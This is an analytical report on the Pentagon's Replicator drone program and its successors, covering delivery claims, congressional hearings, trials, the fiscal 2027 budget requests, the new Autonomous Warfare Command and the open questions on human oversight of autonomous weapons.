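T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until that summer, gave the panel an example from the Army. A brigade commander who had no modern drones received Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and found in exercises that they were some of his most lethal weapons. The commander visited the Replicator office in about May 2025, and his staff then spent roughly an hour listing what still needed fixing. The anecdote is favorable and comes from the program's former director, but it suggests that the drones were useful even though they still needed work.

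Allen expected Replicator's greatest effect to be at sea, where he said the Navy was on track to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. But in June 2026, GAO warned in a public summary of a classified report that the Navy risked not meeting the fleet's urgent needs, partly because it hadn't formally settled who was responsible for what in its robotic and autonomous programs.

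Congress may also have less independent testing to rely on for later drones. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the GAO found in another report that June that faster fielding could outpace the Pentagon's independent test office. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach to AI, says the department has sharply cut its testing of major weapons. If so, the committees will depend more on the services and manufacturers to tell them whether a drone works.

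### Hundreds or thousands

In her last major speech as deputy secretary, in January 2025, Hicks said Replicator was still "on track to meet our stated goal" of multiple thousands of systems by August. Hegseth was more ambiguous in his June 18 written testimony to SASC, which Hicks and Sherman quote. He said Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems" and added that the fiscal 2026 budget would pay for thousands more.

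Hegseth did not say that thousands of drones had arrived, though a senator reading quickly could have thought so. Allen, who left DIU at about that time, said at Brookings that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" to troops by then, and that thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". He counted that as "mission accomplished", but Hicks had promised to field the drones by the deadline, not just to order them. Allen also said that, for fighting on land, the military probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

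Allen's figure is the best available, but it describes the early summer, and factories could have delivered many more drones in the remaining two months. Kumar recalled that AeroVironment was still building the Switchblade 600 "in the single digits" when Replicator selected it, so production had to increase greatly. The company also had shutdowns in early 2025 because of high winds and wildfires in Southern California. Hicks and Sherman mention these as a possible cause of delay, but note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

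After Replicator's deadline passed, a defense official told DefenseScoop that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition" of "proven" systems to their users, but declined to give the systems' status, cost or progress (*DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative — but questions linger*, 2025). Military spokespeople didn't provide updates either.

In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, answered a question about Replicator with "It's alive" and said his forces were using it in live exercises and had made "even greater strides" in recent months. His view is important because his command was the main customer. But he gave no number, and progress that autumn came after Replicator's deadline.

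Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether industry delivered enough drones by the end of August, but think it may have reached the goal since then. On the public evidence, the Pentagon probably missed the original deadline, because it had good reason to announce thousands of deliveries and didn't. The services that received the drones must know how many arrived, and SASC could have asked them in a classified briefing.

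## The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the new command, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, six months before Replicator's deadline, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Stephen Feinberg in writing whether the Pentagon needed "a separate process like Replicator" or could meet urgent needs through its existing procedures. President Donald Trump had chosen Feinberg, a billionaire investor, to succeed Hicks as deputy secretary of defense. According to DefenseScoop's *Stephen Feinberg, Trump’s pick for deputy defense secretary* (2025), Feinberg replied that he would "review the value of initiatives like Replicator". He added that both problems Replicator addressed, fielding drones against China and defending bases against small drones, were still pressing. His answer left him free to keep the goals and drop the organization, which is roughly what the administration did.

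Replicator got little attention at Feinberg's hearing on February 25. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, called it "a very important program" and got Feinberg to promise to brief Congress frequently on Replicator and on drones generally. Feinberg also told the committee that the military needed "autonomy in significant numbers, with a centralized command, effectively 'brain'". He was probably describing how to control the drones, not proposing a new headquarters. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, took his testimony as a sign that Replicator's funding was safer. The testimony was weak evidence for that, because he had endorsed the technology and not the program.

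Emil Michael, a former Uber executive nominated as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was similarly general. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*, he named autonomous systems as one of five priorities, alongside artificial intelligence, quantum computing, directed energy and hypersonic weapons, but said it was hard to go further without classified briefings. He appeared before the committee on March 27 with Michael Duffey, the nominee to run acquisition. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, told Duffey that the Pentagon had to field equipment quickly while keeping it on budget and schedule. In his opening statement, published in the committee's *To Consider the Nominations of* (2025), Duffey called for flexible contracting and more competition. Senators could not hold anyone to such general answers. Feinberg's promise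 to Budd was more useful, though the public can't easily check private briefings.

Wicker was far more specific in April, when he proposed spending $5 billion a year, ten times what he said Replicator had spent so far. He soon had a chance to provide some of that money.

### Money from the reconciliation law

The reconciliation law of July 2025 included $2.5 billion for a range of small drones, according to the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Wicker said that just over $1 billion of it would buy first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using video from the drone's camera. He also mentioned "significant funding" for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) but gave no amount. He didn't say whether the $2.5 billion included the $500 million line that probably completed Replicator's budget.

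Because reconciliation needs only a simple majority, the party in control doesn't have to bargain with the minority over conditions. Conditions are also hard to write into a reconciliation bill, because Senate rules let members have a provision struck out if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to a policy change. A requirement to test a weapon or report on it could easily be struck out on those grounds. An annual appropriations act, by contrast, comes with a long explanatory statement, and the one in March 2024 ordered briefings on each Replicator system.

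The armed services committees could still track the spending through hearings and the next NDAA. In the fiscal 2026 act, for example, they required the Pentagon to set up a working group to assess how many small drones American industry could build and to recommend improvements.

### Who took over Replicator

By the spring of 2026 the Pentagon had divided its work on cheap drones among three organizations:

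- The DAWG, which took over Replicator 1 in 2025. Wicker said it would lead on larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target, and on small uncrewed boats.
- Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which took over Replicator 2 and coordinates defenses against drones.
- Drone Dominance, a program to buy very large numbers of the smallest attack drones. It grew out of an order that Trump issued in June 2025 and a memo that Hegseth issued the next month.

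The division of responsibilities was not always clear to the people running it. At a hearing on March 5, 2026, Major General Steven Marks, the DAWG's director, told one senator that his group handled offense and left defense to the task force. Later he told Angus King, a Maine independent, that defense was part of his mission too, though he may have meant protecting his own drones. When Reed asked about the working group on industry, Marks first said that it was the DAWG, then said "it is sometimes confusing" and explained that it was a separate body he also directed.

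Budd complained that he read about a new effort almost every week, and asked how the Pentagon avoided duplication. Owen West, Hegseth's senior adviser on Drone Dominance, answered that the program worked with generals at the top and with drone pilots from across the services, who all knew one another. These contacts seem a weak safeguard for a program meant to supply hundreds of thousands of drones, though they may help on a small one.

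### The hearing of March 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) records a hearing held four days after Drone Dominance's first trials ended. The questioning was mostly friendly and lasted less than an hour and a half, and nobody mentioned Replicator by name. Travis Metz, Drone Dominance's manager and a former venture capitalist, said he had committed $1.1 billion over 18 months. He planned four rounds of competition, each with harder tests, larger orders and lower prices.

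West said the Pentagon had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for small drones that cost adversaries about $500. The first 30,000 drones would cost $5,000 each, and Metz aimed to get the price below $2,000 by the end of the program. Wicker expected 300,000 drones by 2027. The first order would use $150 million, leaving enough to buy the other 270,000 at about $3,500 each. The program could therefore reach 300,000 even if the price stayed well above Metz's goal.

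Wicker asked where the money would come from for Group 2 drones, which are the next size up from Group 1, cost more and need a more complex industry. He acknowledged that the senators would be the source, but he wanted to hear the plan. West said that his team worked only on Group 1, drones under 20 pounds, though batteries and motors developed for those would help with larger ones. He said the program could run the same kind of competition for Group 2 if Congress provided more money, but he gave no plan or amount. Wicker suggested another hearing.

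The gap mattered because the small drones don't suit the war Replicator was meant to prepare for. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether anyone from Indo-Pacific Command had attended the trials. Metz didn't say, but conceded that many of these drones were ruled out for many missions in the Pacific because of the distances. Marks agreed that the military needed weapons that could fly much farther, and offered to discuss the DAWG's work in a classified session. The public part of the effort had thus moved toward the kind of drone that dominates in Ukraine, and the part closest to Replicator's original purpose stayed secret.

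Trump's 2025 order required a report within 90 days on which existing programs drones could replace at lower cost or with greater effect. In his opening statement, Reed asked whether Hegseth had submitted it. No witness addressed the question.

### The trials at Fort Benning

The Pentagon had invited 25 companies to Fort Benning, Georgia, for two weeks of trials. About 100 soldiers, marines and special operations troops helped design the missions and then flew the drones. One mission required a drone to fly 10 kilometers into a forest and hit a target. Troops scored each drone on how it performed and, separately, on whether they would take it to war. They had only two hours of training on each model, which Metz treated as a rough test of whether ordinary units could use it.

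Reed called this "exactly the right way to do things", and it addresses a common failure, in which the Pentagon buys a weapon that meets its written requirements but that troops dislike. However, the trials were easier than combat. Metz said the second round, in August, would fully jam satellite navigation and communications while the counter-drone task force tried to shoot down every drone. He was ordering the first 30,000 drones before that test, but he expected units to use up most of them in training within months, which limits the harm from a bad choice.

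Scores from pilots are also better evidence of whether a drone is easy to use and hits its target than of how it will hold up in storage or how its software will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Metz said that some companies had already used automated target recognition for the last 100 meters of flight. Hirono noted that maintenance, storage and software updates make up about 70 percent of a typical weapon's lifetime cost. Metz replied that the drones were consumable and would not sit on the shelf for long. He thought realistic training would use hundreds of thousands a year. At $2,000 each, 300,000 drones would cost $600 million a year for training alone.

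### Complaints about pace

Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, had recently visited Odessa, where Ukrainians showed her a room full of drones. They told her that none were American, because American models cost too much and weren't advanced enough. She said that Ukrainian makers changed their designs every two weeks while the Pentagon was treating six months as fast, and that she didn't know "how we think we're going to compete."

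Metz pointed out that Ukrainian companies had competed at Fort Benning. He later answered Shaheen's complaint more directly, telling Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, that the six-month cycle applied to the physical drones and that companies could retrain some of the drones' software every night or every week. Retraining can counter an enemy's new jamming method if the remedy is software, but not if it is new hardware, such as the fiber-optic cables that some drones now trail so that nobody can jam their signal.

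Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had traveled to Odessa with Shaheen, established that West had last visited Ukraine in 2018 and that Metz had never been. He said he didn't know how they could run the program without going. He also called $1 billion or $2 billion "totally inadequate" and wanted an effort on the scale of the nuclear arms and space programs. Metz estimated that Ukraine built about 4.5 million drones in 2025, so the 300,000 that Wicker expected would equal less than a month of Ukrainian production.

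### "On the loop"

Reed asked about command and control, which had also been a problem for Replicator. He warned that fielding many autonomous systems brought "an increased chance for miscalculation", and said that connecting them to the command system took more than buying equipment. Metz, who had 28 seconds to reply, said that operators were "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time" and that Pentagon lawyers were checking every step against the laws of war.

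A person *on* the loop supervises the weapon and can step in, but doesn't have to approve each attack as a person *in* the loop does. The Pentagon's directive still treats such a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets. Most of Metz's drones had a human pilot, so they may well have needed a pilot's decision to attack, but his answer didn't establish that. He also didn't explain how one supervisor would keep track of many fast drones at once, which was closer to what Reed had asked.

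American forces had just used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, against Iran. The drone was LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, followed up by asking whether artificial intelligence was helping to choose targets in that operation. Marks would answer only in a classified session, so Kelly also deferred his questions about who had validated the systems and what human oversight existed when a drone selected a target.

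Kelly then asked about the general rule. He said the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment doesn't necessarily involve a person in the decision to strike, and that Congress hadn't set a rule of its own. Marks answered that every weapon has to comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly doubted that this law had dealt with the issue and urged the committee to write a framework before the military bought many more autonomous weapons. Kelly had the stronger argument, because Marks addressed whether an attack is lawful but not who, or what, decides to make it.

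### The fiscal 2027 request

The next budget request was on a different scale. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, puts the fiscal 2027 request for Drone Dominance at $53.6 billion. The label had come to cover much more than small attack drones:

| Purpose | Request, in billions |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 |
| Defending against them | $14.4 |
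| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 |
| Software and systems for drones to work together | $4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 |

The first line alone is more than three times the yearly sum Wicker had proposed. These categories describe purposes, not organizations, so they don't show how much the DAWG would control.

On October 14, 2026, Hegseth told an Army conference that the Pentagon was seeking about $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. He called it a one-time investment and spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", rising to millions later. Oliverio calls this sum separate from the budget request, but also says it is unclear from the request whether the two overlap. The two sums are so close in size and purpose that they may well be mostly the same money. If so, the Pentagon wanted a total of roughly $50 billion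 for drones rather than $100 billion.

The Senate's appropriators objected to relying on one-time money for defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $92 billion more than the administration's regular request, for priorities that included drones and defenses against them. It said that progress depended on steady increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans, says the bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into regular funding.

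So Hegseth's own party supported spending more on drones but wanted to provide the money every year. The appropriators were protecting their role, since the armed services committees draft the defense part of a reconciliation bill, but they also had the better argument. Metz had told senators that training alone would use up hundreds of thousands of drones a year, and Wicker had said in March that steady orders must continue "for quite a few years". Companies that expand for a single large purchase may have to shrink again afterward.

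### A command for robotic warfare

SASC wanted a permanent organization too. In June 2026 it approved a version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that would create a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region, like Indo-Pacific Command, or for one kind of mission. Hegseth at first took a smaller step. That summer he ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, reporting directly to Pentagon leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

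On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). SASC had proposed the idea more than three months earlier, though that doesn't prove Hegseth took it from the committee. He promised the command "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The services normally buy weapons and train people to use them, while combatant commands do the fighting. Hegseth said the new command would "fuse procurement with operations" and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Each service would also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

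A separate command is nearly the opposite of Replicator's design, in which Hicks left buying to the services so that they would change their own habits. It could let the services leave drones to somebody else. But if the command had its own budget, Congress could track that budget from year to year, and SASC would vet the commander. The greater risk is in testing, because if one organization buys, evaluates and fights with the same drones, the committee will have a greater need for a tester who doesn't report to it.

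Hegseth put West, who by then directed DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, jointly in charge of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. Senate appropriators objected in 2023 to DIU acquiring weapons, and they could raise the same objection to the new command. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's leaders issued an internal memo on November 30 with near-term deadlines for setting up the command. Hegseth's target for establishing it is October 1, 2027, and he said in September that the Pentagon would work with Congress on the necessary legislation.

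Congress was running late on both the NDAA and defense appropriations. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA in early June, after arguments over the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate appropriators' summary of their spending bill still cites the Senate's version, S. 4784, rather than an enacted law. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a final text by early December.

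*How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four defense committees had marked up the spending request by August. The fourth was presumably the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15. The fiscal year had begun six weeks earlier, so the Pentagon was presumably relying on another continuing resolution while trying to start a new effort.

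Kelly's question about who decides to strike also remained open. The June 2026 proposals to require human judgment by law would partly answer it if Congress adopts them. Until then, Congress's main check on these weapons is the annual report on approvals and waivers, which the Pentagon must send to the defense committees through 2029.
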